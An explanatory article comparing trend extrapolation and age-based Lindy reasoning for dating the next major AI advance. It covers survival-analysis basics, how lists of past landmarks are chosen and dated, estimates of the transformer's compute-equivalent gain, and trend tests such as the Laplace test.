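# Forecasting the timing of major AI advances: trend extrapolation versus age-based reasoning

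## Two ways to date the next advance

Forecasters often use one of two methods to estimate when the next major advance in artificial intelligence will arrive. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past events or measurements and extending it to a future date. Age-based reasoning means estimating how long something will continue from how long it has lasted so far. Both methods predate modern AI and apply to other subjects too. Their estimates for the next advance can differ by many years.

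The date of the next advance matters most to people who doubt that today's systems will reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work) just by getting bigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls them "paradigm shift advocates". They think deep learning is a sound foundation but still lacks something, which some of them expect better architectures to supply in the 2030s or 2040s. Anyone who holds this view needs to estimate when the missing invention will arrive before estimating when general AI will.

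*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the discoveries that led to current language models. The four most recent are modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) and test-time reasoning (2024). Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, which learn useful features from raw data without a programmer specifying them. The transformer is a network design that relates every word in a passage directly to the others and processes them in parallel during training, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Test-time reasoning lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, so that more computing at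 the time of use improves the result.

A landmark is an innovation that a given list counts as a major advance, together with its date. A gap is the time between two successive landmarks, and the open gap is the time from the latest landmark to today.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Peter, go over this list in December 2026. Ruth subtracts the dates and gets gaps of seven, five and two years. She says the next landmark should come very soon, because the gaps are shrinking and about two years have passed since 2024. Peter objects that the last two entries are improvements to the transformer, and that nothing since 2017 has mattered as much. The transformer is nine and a half years old. With no other information, Peter follows a rule of thumb called Lindy's law and uses that age as the median wait for a successor, which gives even odds of one by the middle of 2036.

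Much of this disagreement comes from which events Ruth and Peter count, rather than from their methods. Ruth counts every landmark, while Peter counts only those on the scale of the transformer. If Peter applied the age-based method to Ruth's list, he would measure from 2024 and get a median wait of about two years. If Ruth tried to extrapolate from Peter's list, she would have only one recent gap, from deep learning to the transformer, and one gap can't show a trend. The choice of events alone changes Peter's answer by more than seven years.

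### Three dates that are easy to confuse

"The next major advance" can mean the next innovation, the day a measured ability passes some level, or the end of a current trend.

The wait for an innovation ends when somebody invents something, so both methods apply, Ruth's to the past gaps and Peter's to the open one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls predicting the changes that would come from "true" paradigm shifts near impossible. Its candidates for such shifts range from hardware modelled on neurons to explicit models of the world inside the AI. But the difficulty it describes is mostly in predicting what the next paradigm will be and what it will do, and estimating a date requires less information. An insurer can estimate the yearly rate of house fires without knowing which house will burn, although an insurer has thousands of fires to count and Ruth has four landmarks.

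A capability threshold is a measured level of performance that counts as an advance when a model reaches it, whatever innovation made that possible. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tracks the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. A forecaster might ask when that length will reach a working month. Trend extrapolation suits this question because there is a series of measurements to extend. Age-based reasoning is little help, because the time since the last threshold was crossed depends on where someone chose to set the thresholds, and it leaves out both how far performance is from the next one and how fast it is improving. Extrapolation can still run into measurement problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving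 rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Innovations and thresholds can be years apart. Astral Codex Ten counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, the transformer's first commercial success, and attributes most of that time to scaling up. A forecaster in 2017 who had correctly predicted the invention could still have been badly wrong about when the public would notice.

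Extending a trend's curve cannot show how long the trend will last, because the extension assumes that it continues. A companion essay, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends modelling the process behind the trend when it is understood well enough. An epidemiologist can say roughly when an epidemic will slow from how fast it spreads and how many people remain to be infected, and an engineer could have calculated that ramjets reach a maximum speed of around 3,500 kilometres an hour. Where no such model exists, the essay estimates the trend's remaining life from its age. It dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019 and so expects about seven more years. It also collects forecasts that predicted too early that a trend would level off, including a long run of United Nations projections for falling birth rates.

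A trend can also end by speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case text from OpenAI's own codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. By this measure the present trend is ten months old, and an age-based forecaster should give it a median of ten more months. The seven-year figure belongs to a different and much vaguer trend, so anyone asking how long "the trend" will last has to specify which one they mean.

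These dates also depend on each other. Suppose a fitted curve puts some threshold two years away, and the trend has run for seven years. Gott's rule, the general form of the age-based estimate, gives a probability of 1/(1+Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age. With Y equal to 2/7, the chance that the trend lasts long enough is 7/9, or about 78%. The threshold date therefore has to account for a 22% chance that the trend ends first, in addition to any error in the curve fit. The wait for an innovation may also depend on the trend. Astral Codex Ten argues that the leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, and that if scaling stalled they would quickly try the proposals they already have. If so, a new paradigm becomes much more likely when the old trend fails, and a forecaster who treats the two events as independent will get both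 dates wrong.

### Hazard rates and elapsed time

Some vocabulary from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifespans, helps in comparing Ruth and Peter. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) sets it out. Here the lifespan is the length of the open gap, which ends when the next landmark arrives.

Let T be the total length of the gap. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the gap lasts longer than t:

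S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance per unit of time that the landmark arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. Formally it is f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of T. Either function determines the other, because survival falls exponentially with the hazard accumulated so far:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

The simplest case is a constant hazard rate, λ. Events then form a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently and average λt over t years. *Exponential*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, gives the ticks of a Geiger counter as an example. The time between events has the survival function S(t) = e^(−λt), with a mean of 1/λ and a median of ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ.

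Take a rate of 0.1 landmarks a year. The median wait is the t at which e^(−0.1t) equals one half, which is 6.9 years. The mean wait is 10 years. Now suppose that nine and a half years have already passed with no landmark. The probability of waiting at least s years more is

S(9.5 + s) / S(9.5) = e^(−0.1(9.5 + s)) / e^(−0.1 × 9.5) = e^(−0.1s)

The nine and a half years cancel out of the calculation, so the median remaining wait is still 6.9 years, as it was on the first day. It will be the same after another decade without an advance. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and the constant-rate process is the only one in continuous time that has it.

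If the arrival of landmarks is memoryless, Ruth cannot say that one is due, and Peter cannot say that a long wait so far points to a long wait ahead. Ruth has to answer that the rate is rising, so a constant-rate model is wrong. Peter can answer that the wait so far is uninformative only to a forecaster who knows the rate. For one who doesn't, each year without a landmark is evidence for a lower rate. Ord shows that under this kind of uncertainty, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall over time even though the true hazard stays fixed.

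Peter's estimate implies a hazard rate of one divided by the present age. For the transformer, that is about 0.105 a year, almost the same as in the example above. If the rate stayed at 0.105, the median wait would be 6.6 years. Peter's median is 9.5 years because the implied rate falls as the wait continues, and would halve by the middle of 2036 if no advance had come by then.

Forecasters also need to distinguish the median from the mean here. In the constant-rate example, the mean is longer (10 years against 6.9) because a few very long gaps raise it, and 63% of gaps end before the mean. The difference is much larger with age-based estimates. People state Lindy's law sometimes as a claim about the median remaining time and sometimes about the average, and Ord points out that the two versions are incompatible. If the median remaining wait always equals the age, the mean is infinite. If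 the mean always equals the age, the median is only about 0.41 times the age, or 3.9 years for the transformer. A forecaster who says "on average, as long again" could therefore mean an even chance by late 2030 or, as in Peter's median version, by mid-2036.

### What each forecaster takes for granted

Ruth needs a stable pattern and enough data to see it. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, states that the basic assumption of extrapolation is that a variable will continue to behave as it has in the past, and calls extrapolating from fewer than five observations risky. Ruth has only three gaps, and their shrinkage depends on the 2022 entry. Without it, her list has two gaps of seven years each.

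Even a long series can mislead when its latest points are unusual. Armstrong's main example is the price of petrol in the United States, which rose sharply between 1979 and 1981. A forecaster who extended the curve would have predicted rapidly rising prices. Armstrong attributed the jump to collusion among oil producers, which economists expect to break down eventually. He therefore drew a straight line from the 1981 price back to the long-term trend by 1987, and that forecast worked well through 1997. It succeeded because he knew why prices had risen, whereas Ruth has no comparable explanation for why five years should have become two.

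Peter needs something odder, which is ignorance of the relevant time scale. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that Gott's rule is fit for use only when the phenomenon has no identifiable time scale, and illustrates the danger with baseball. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series since 1908. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title. Giving each of the 30 major-league clubs an equal chance every season makes the probability of such a drought (29/30)^99, or 3.5%. Caves does not claim that equal chances are right, only that a reasonable assumption leads somewhere very different. Players retire and owners sell up on scales far shorter than a century, and anyone who knows that much about baseball already knows too much to use the rule. (The Cubs won in 2016. Equal chances put about 24% on a title within those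 eight years and Gott's rule about 7%, though a single result proves little.)

AI research has time scales, such as the life of a generation of chips or the years it takes to train a researcher. Peter has to maintain that none of them helps much in predicting how long it will take to find a successor to the transformer. That position is defensible because nobody has a tested model that predicts dates of invention from chips and researchers, but that could change. Ord regards the age-based estimate as a good starting point when information is scarce, and expects other methods to overtake it as evidence about the true survival curve comes in. Some of that evidence is already available, since the seven years from deep learning to the transformer show how long such an advance can take. An estimate based on the transformer's age alone does not use it.

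## Choosing and dating the list of past advances

The seven-year gap between deep learning and the transformer depends on judging that both are landmarks, that nothing between them is, and that they date from 2010 and 2017. Anyone making such a list has to decide what kinds of events qualify, how large they must be, which moment in an invention's history counts as its date, and whether ideas that arrived together make one entry or several. These choices affect both forecasting methods, because the trend in past gaps and the time since the last advance are calculated from the listed dates.

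### Lists in use

Scott Alexander's full list in Astral Codex Ten has six entries. The first two, which Ruth does not use, are neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron (a network with at least one layer of artificial neurons between its input and its output) in 1967. The list includes only discoveries that led to modern language models. Alexander wanted it for a kind of family tree in which all of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, and he was asking how far back a future general AI would branch off from them. Rough dates are enough for that, and he introduces his with the words "something like".

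They are less useful to Ruth. "The 1950s" is too vague a date to measure a gap from, so her longest possible series starts in 1967. The inclusion rule is also awkward for Peter. He needs a rule that the event he is forecasting could satisfy, and an invention that replaced the transformer might not be a step toward language models.

The Median Group, a research group, published a much longer list in 2018 and later revised the model it had built from that list. *More Insight Timelines*, a short post that calls for similar lists in other fields, notes that the entries go back to China's Han dynasty, which ended in the year 220. The group counts insights, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that let machines do more without using more resources, so it excludes progress that came only from bigger computers. According to a review of forecasting models by Epoch AI, a research organisation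 that tracks trends in AI, an insight had to be at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward.

The group wanted to know when AI research would be complete. Its model starts from a guess at what share of the necessary insights people have already found, then adds new ones at a steady rate, taken from a straight line fitted to discoveries since 1945. A simplified version shows how the list affects the answer. Suppose a forecaster has listed n insights and thinks every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance that k more insights will complete the set is then

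k / (n + k)

This is Gott's rule applied to insights instead of years. With 100 insights on the list and one more arriving each year, the chance of completion within 50 years is 50/150, or one third. If including smaller insights doubles both the list and the yearly rate, the chance is still one third. But if a historian adds 50 insights from before 1945 to the original list, the rate stays at one a year, because the line is fitted only to later discoveries, and the chance falls to 50/200, or one quarter. It is strange that finding more old insights can delay the model's forecast date for general AI.

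Epoch AI reports far lower probabilities from the real model: 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. These figures imply a starting guess that most of the necessary insights are still undiscovered. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% of the total weight.

The European Commission's *AI History Timeline* is meant to give an easy overview of breakthroughs from 1950 to the present. Its data come from *Selected AI Breakthroughs For The AI Watch Timeline*, which sorts the breakthroughs by field of AI. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, last updated the file in October 2024 and describes its selection as "inspired by sources available online". That is reasonable for a website chart, but other people couldn't use that description to decide whether a new invention belongs on the list and be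 sure of reaching the same answer.

The same organisation counts far fewer events when it uses a stricter criterion. The Joint Research Centre's *Historical Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* analyses only three main paradigm shifts in the field's history. Knowledge4Policy's *Report published! Historical Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Commission's summary, treats deep learning as the latest of them. In its account, each shift begins a cycle of bold predictions, heavy investment and disappointment. The summary also lists "continuous AI progress" among its observations and points readers to the timeline, so a forecaster could use the same page to describe AI history as three shifts or as continuous progress.

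At the other extreme, Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* merges several sources into a list of 529 events, from ancient automata to projected future milestones. A forecaster would have to remove the projections before measuring anything.

### Which date to use

Inventions rarely have a single date. Ruth's list dates the transformer to its 2017 paper, but it dates reinforcement learning from human feedback to 2022, when the method reached the public in chatbots. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had demonstrated that method in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. The list also dates test-time reasoning to 2024, although researchers at Google showed in January 2022 that large language models solve more problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the intermediate steps.

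If Ruth dated every advance by its first working demonstration, her dates would be 2010, 2017, 2017 and 2022. The gaps would be seven, zero and five years instead of seven, five and two, so they would no longer shrink steadily. Her open gap would also grow from about two years to nearly five, and any age-based estimate would grow with it. If she used wide public adoption instead, the transformer and human feedback would share a date, because ChatGPT made both famous in 2022.

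The date of the working demonstration is usually the best one for forecasting when somebody will invent something. People can recognise a first idea as important only years later, so a list dated by first ideas will always be missing the newest ones. Adoption can come years after the invention, as it did for the transformer. Whichever date the forecaster chooses, the list has to use the same kind throughout.

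Careless dating also causes problems, especially when the gaps between advances are short. A one-year error hardly matters when gaps last decades, but Ruth's latest gap is two years, so an error of one year in either date would change it by half. Globaïa's editors checked exact dates against Wikidata and Wikipedia, and flagged events whose verified year differed from the one originally listed.

### Whether the transformer was one event

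Peter's estimate starts from the transformer, so he needs it to be a single event of a definite size. Some researchers doubt that it was. Attention, an operation that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, appeared in 2014 and was already a major advance in machine translation. Self-attention, which applies the same operation among the words of one passage, appeared between 2014 and 2017. The 2017 transformer paper replaced the LSTM's word-by-word memory with self-attention, ran several attention operations side by side and arranged the layers in a particular way. On this view, the transformer was one stage in a long run of smaller improvements, and the switch from hand-designed translation systems to neural ones, which began in 2014, is a better example of a sudden break.

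If attention gets its own entry in Ruth's list, the seven years from deep learning to the transformer split into four and three, and her series of gaps becomes four, three, five and two years. If she also listed each idea in the 2017 paper separately, she would add several gaps of zero, which would reflect only how many ideas the researchers put into one paper.

The last piece of the bundle still dates from 2017, so Peter's open gap can still start there. But he is waiting for something "on the scale of the transformer", and if the 2017 paper contributed only the final part of a larger change, that scale is smaller than he thought. More recent inventions might then qualify, in which case his wait started later.

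### Measuring the size of an innovation

The usual measure of an advance's size is its compute-equivalent gain, where compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, its gain is 2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the transformer's gain using data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts each model's error from its size, amount of training data and publication year, then added a term for whether the model was a transformer. They estimated the gain at 9.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 34.5. The paper's March 2024 preprint had put it at 7.2.

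Successive gains multiply, so researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that all improvements in training algorithms since 2014 had a combined gain of around 20,000, which makes the transformer's share

ln 9.6 / ln 20,000 ≈ 23%

They also cite a direct comparison on English-to-French translation, in which a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from 2014. Ho and colleagues warn that their own method cannot reliably measure the effect of specific innovations, and recommend experiments instead.

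Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a higher level. Because the gap widened as the models improved, no single number describes how large an advance the transformer was. The researchers extended the curves to estimate that the transformer made compute about 77 times as effective at the amounts developers used in 2017, and 352 times at those of 2023.

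Most of the other changes they tested had gains below 2. The main exception was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Its gain at 2023 levels was 3.7, and the remaining changes together came to 2.6. Multiplying the transformer's 352 by 3.7 and 2.6 gives roughly the total gain of 3,360 that the researchers could account for. On the logarithmic scale, the transformer makes up 72% of that total, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together 88%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

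That conclusion favours Peter's short list, but it rests on a long extrapolation. None of the models in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by 2023 standards, and small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve become large errors in the 352 figure. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

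The experiments also can't show whether the transformer was a single step. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so their figure covers everything that changed between the two designs, whether it came from the 2017 paper or the earlier work on attention.

Dividing a bundle into parts is difficult because the parts overlap. When the researchers measured changes one at a time and multiplied the results, they got a combined gain of 21.7. When they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9. Anyone who sizes the parts separately for a list will therefore count some of the same improvement more than once.

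Because the transformer's gain grows with compute, it would have failed a threshold of 100 in 2017 and passed it in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important innovation may look modest in small tests, so some inventions from 2025 or 2026 could prove larger than anyone has yet measured. The list would then omit recent landmarks, which is the opposite of the usual bias towards recent events.

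### The dispute over what else has happened since 2017

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described much more frequent advances. He wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and every once in a while 10 times. He guessed that together they have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4 each year.

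Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that figure, which he takes to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. He roughly estimates, relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together produced less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. He puts better training data, methods for handling longer texts, and engineering for particular chips in separate categories.

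Byrnes suspects that some of Amodei's total comes from counting the same progress twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, then buy more chips and fall to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain. An outsider, though, would see more chips used at the same efficiency as before.

Byrnes gives an example in which new algorithms may account for little of a large improvement. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. A recent small model called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but they illustrate why not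 every jump in performance should count as a landmark.

Readers challenged Byrnes in the comments. One listed techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and argued that one of them, a training method called Muon, gives a roughly twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that their study only goes up to mid-2023, and that he considers several of the later techniques important. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei runs a company that trains some of the best.

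The question for Peter is whether anything since 2017 has had a gain of at least 10. If Byrnes is right that all the core improvements since 2018 multiply to less than 10, none of them can have reached 10 alone. If Amodei is right, some advances have, but Peter may not have heard of them because companies keep many of their methods secret. A list made from public sources will miss any that are still secret.

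Compute-equivalent gain is also a poor measure of some landmarks. Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful without reducing the compute needed to train them. One of Byrnes's commenters thinks the measure still applies, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. For reasoning models, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimated tenfold gain, and note that these models cost much more to run.

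### How a higher threshold lengthens the gaps

The Astral Codex Ten list can show the effect of the size of the advances alone. In his forecast, Alexander applies two thresholds to the list, one for inventions as revolutionary as the transformer and one for those as revolutionary as deep learning. The table below leaves out the entry dated only to the 1950s, assumes the 1967 entry passes every threshold, and calculates gaps by subtracting calendar years.

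| Smallest event admitted | Dates kept | Gaps in years | Mean gap | Open gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any entry | 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 43, 7, 5, 2 | 14.3 | 2 |
| The transformer | 1967, 2010, 2017 | 43, 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Deep learning | 1967, 2010 | 43 | 43 | 16 |

Every row covers the same history, but the mean gap triples and the open gap grows eightfold. Removing an entry from the middle of a list merges the gaps on either side of it, and removing the latest entry adds the gap before it to the open gap.

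Suppose innovations of all sizes arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ, and each has an independent probability p of exceeding the threshold. The large ones then form a Poisson process with rate pλ, so the mean gap between them is 1/(pλ). With two innovations a year and a 5% chance that each is large, the mean gap is ten years. If the chance is only 1%, the mean gap is fifty years.

A high threshold also leaves very little data, with only two gaps between advances in the transformer row and one in the deep learning row. *More Insight Timelines* suggests judging the relative importance of each entry, which would keep smaller advances on the list but give them less weight. The forecaster would still have to decide how many small advances equal one transformer, and answers based on the measurements above differ by a factor of more than thirty.

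### Fixing the list before looking at the gaps

A forecaster who can see the gaps between advances while choosing which ones to list can produce almost any pattern, often without meaning to. Peter could guard against this as follows.

1. Write down the event to forecast, and check that the inclusion rule would admit it. "A new way of designing or training AI models" would admit a successor to the transformer, while "a step towards language models" might not.
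2. Set the threshold in a stated unit and at a stated scale, such as a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at the largest training runs of the time. The transformer passes with an estimated 77. Chinchilla scaling fails with 3.7 even at 2023 levels.
3. Choose one kind of date for every entry, such as the first published working demonstration.
4. Count ideas from the same paper once. Give an earlier idea its own entry only if it passes the threshold alone.
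5. Take candidates from a broad source that someone else compiled, remove the dates, and ask a person with no stake in the forecast to mark each one as in, out or undecided.
6. Save the result, put the dates back, and calculate the gaps with the undecided entries included and then without them.

Whether test-time reasoning belongs on the list would probably be undecided, since its estimated gain is right at the threshold. If Peter leaves it out and lists nothing else after 2017, his open gap is nine and a half years. Adding it, dated to the 2022 demonstration, shortens the gap to just under five years. He should publish both figures.

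## Testing whether the gaps are shrinking

Ruth's forecast depends on landmarks arriving faster than they used to. Her gaps of seven, five and two years are weak evidence of this, because three unequal gaps can fall in six orders, so chance alone would make them shrink steadily one time in six. A proper test compares the whole series with what a constant rate would produce. A constant rate is a serious possibility. Astral Codex Ten argues that the time between advances usually stays roughly constant as a field grows, though it predicts that AI will move faster.

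### The Laplace trend test

Engineers face a similar question when they want to know whether an ageing machine is breaking down more often. One of their standard tools is the Laplace trend test, which checks whether events bunch towards the end of a period. (Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before, is a separate idea.)

Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, derives the test from a property of the Poisson process. If the rate is constant and n events happened in a period of length T, each event was equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. A single date then has a mean of T/2 and a variance of T²/12. The average of n dates has the same mean and a standard deviation of T × sqrt(1/(12n)). The test measures how far the observed average is from the midpoint, in units of that standard deviation:

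U = (mean of t − T/2) / (T × sqrt(1/(12n)))

A positive U means events came late in the period. Under a constant rate, U approximately follows the standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 5% of the time. Lindqvist gives the example of a machine that failed at times 5, 12 and 17 in a period of 20. The average failure time is 11.3 and U is 0.40. A constant rate would produce a U at least that large about a third of the time.

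To use Alexander's full list, a forecaster has to replace "the 1950s" with a year. A reasonable choice is 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, an early neural network. That entry starts the clock and does not count as an event. The other five came 9, 52, 59, 64 and 66 years later, an average of 50. From the start of 1958 to December 2026 is 68.9 years, so

U = (50 − 34.5) / (68.9 × sqrt(1/60)) = 15.5 / 8.9 ≈ 1.75

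If the rate were constant, the probability of a U at least this high (the one-sided p-value) would be about 0.04. This figure uses a normal approximation, and five events are few for that, but the exact calculation also gives 0.04.

Peter would remove the 2022 and 2024 entries because he considers them improvements to the transformer. The average of the remaining three is 40 years, U falls to 5.5/11.5, or about 0.48, and the p-value rises to 0.31. The evidence for acceleration therefore depends on the two entries that Ruth and Peter disagree about, so the test cannot settle their argument.

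Other reasonable choices also change the result.

| Version of the list | Events counted | U | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's dates, from 1958 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Human feedback moved to 2017 and reasoning to 2022, when researchers first demonstrated them | 5 | 1.59 | 0.06 |
| Without the 2022 and 2024 entries | 3 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Clock started in 1967 | 4 | 2.46 | 0.007 |
| Clock started in 2010 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

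The last row tests only the three gaps in Ruth's original argument, and it shows little. Most of the evidence comes from the 43 years without a landmark before 2010. That supports the claim that landmarks have been more frequent since deep learning than before it, but Ruth's argument requires that they are still becoming more frequent.

A one-sided test is also lenient, because she tested for shrinking gaps after noticing them. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, describe the two-sided test, which checks for a trend in either direction, as typical. Using that test would double her p-value to 0.08.

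They also warn against ignoring the time since the last event, which earlier researchers found can bias the result considerably. If Ruth counted the 2024 landmark but ended the observation period that year, U would be 2.0. U falls as the time since that landmark grows, which weakens her case. If nothing else qualifies as a landmark, U will drop below 1.645 in about March 2028.

The engineering handbook from NIST describes two alternatives to the Laplace test. The reverse arrangement test uses only the order of the gaps and counts the pairs in which the later one is longer. Alexander's completed gaps are 9, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so only one pair out of ten qualifies, the 9 followed by the 43. With no trend the average would be five, and the probability of one or none is 4%. The Military Handbook test calculates

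Z = 2 × (sum of ln(T/t) over all events)

and treats a small Z as a sign of a rising rate. With five events, Z has to be below 3.9 to be significant at the 5% level. Alexander's list gives 5.2, for a p-value of 0.12. NIST recommends this test when the rate may be following a power law and the Laplace test when it may be rising exponentially, and nobody knows which kind of trend AI research would follow. The handbook also says that significant results are hard to get from small numbers of events.

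### Fitting a rising rate

reliability's *ROCOF*, a help page for a software library used by engineers, sets out the usual next step. If the Laplace test finds a significant trend, the engineer fits a power-law process. In this kind of Poisson process, the expected number of events by time t is

N(t) = a × tᵇ

An exponent b of 1 means a constant rate, and anything higher means a rising one. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed dates most probable, is

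b = n / (sum of ln(T/t) over all events)

For Alexander's five events the logarithms are 2.04, 0.28, 0.16, 0.07 and 0.04. They add up to 2.59, so b is 5/2.59, or about 1.9. The fit sets a so that the expected number of events up to today is five. The present rate is then 5 × 1.93/68.9, or 0.14 landmarks a year. The median wait s is the time in which the process expects another ln 2 (about 0.69) landmarks:

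5 × [(1 + s/68.9)^1.93 − 1] = 0.69

This gives 4.8 years, or autumn 2031. A constant rate of five landmarks in 68.9 years would give 9.6.

Five events are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6, which means a falling rate, to 4.0, which means a steeply rising one. If the expected total stays at five, the median wait is 16 years at the low end of that interval and 2.3 years at the high end. The expected total is also uncertain, because a process that averages five events in such a period will often produce three or eight. Estimates of the exponent also tend to be too high in small samples. The standard correction multiplies the estimate by (n − 1)/n, which lowers it to 1.5 and lengthens the median wait to six years.

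The formula is also very sensitive to early events, since T/t is largest for them. The 1967 entry, the multi-layer perceptron, supplies 2.04 of the total of 2.59. If Ruth decided it was not a landmark, the exponent would jump to 7.2 and the median wait would shrink to a year and a half. It is hard to trust a forecast for the 2030s that depends mostly on an invention from the 1960s. Peter's shorter list gives an exponent of 1.2, close to a constant rate, and a median wait of 13 years. But his list fails the Laplace test, so an engineer following the usual procedure would not have fitted the curve to it.

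### Where shrinking gaps lead

A simpler way to extend Ruth's pattern is to assume that each gap is a fixed fraction r of the one before. Her gaps went from seven years to two in two steps, so

r = sqrt(2/7) ≈ 0.53

The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of three successive gaps depends only on the first and last gaps, so the five-year gap in the middle does not affect it.

The gaps after 2024 should then have been about 1.07, 0.57 and 0.31 years, and so on. There is no last gap in this series, but together the gaps take up only a limited time:

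2 × (r + r² + r³ + …) = 2r / (1 − r) ≈ 2.3 years

If the gaps between major AI advances had kept shrinking by a factor of 0.53 each time, counting from the start of 2024, infinitely many advances would have arrived by about spring 2026. That didn't happen, so the gaps have not kept shrinking at that rate.

The literal version could have been rejected before 2026. Any constant factor below 1 would require infinitely many inventions in a finite time, but researchers need at least a few weeks to run an experiment and write it up. The pattern therefore had to break eventually, and the missed date shows that it already has for this list.

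Ruth can still hold that the rate is rising. The power-law process has a rising rate and never produces infinitely many events in a finite time. Gaps could also shrink towards a minimum of, say, a year, or shrink by a smaller proportion each time. Her list may also be missing a few recent landmarks, and adding them would support her view that the pace is increasing.

The predicted end date was never precise. If the last landmark had come a year earlier, the gaps would have been seven, five and one years, and the predicted end would have been August 2023. If it had come a year later, the predicted end would be September 2030, and the forecast would still be open. When the landmark dates are rough, the failure in 2026 is strong evidence only about the exact rule tested.

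In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of the LSTM, applied the same arithmetic to computing. His series begins with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator in 1623. About two centuries later, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer. About a century after that, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing founded theoretical computer science, and Konrad Zuse built the first working programmable machines. The World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. Each gap is roughly half the previous one, so Schmidhuber expected the next radical change by 2015 and the end of the series by about 2040.

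Schmidhuber found the same halving across all of human history. Taking a lifetime as 80 years and counting back from 2040, he put the human migration out of Africa at 512 lifetimes, the bow and arrow at 256 and agriculture at 128. The series continues down to the personal computer and the web at half a lifetime. He allowed an error of a little over 10% on each date, which is several thousand years for the oldest entries.

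### How forgetting can look like acceleration

Schmidhuber told readers to be suspicious of his own list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the end of the series, so he might have picked events that fitted the pattern. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noted that printing reached the West in about 1444, Europeans rediscovered America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. This historian could have predicted that history would converge in about 1540.

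He suggests this happens because people give roughly equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that double in length as they go further back. The last ten years get about as much space as the ten years before them, the twenty before those, and the forty before those. People forget most old events, and the few they remember are far apart.

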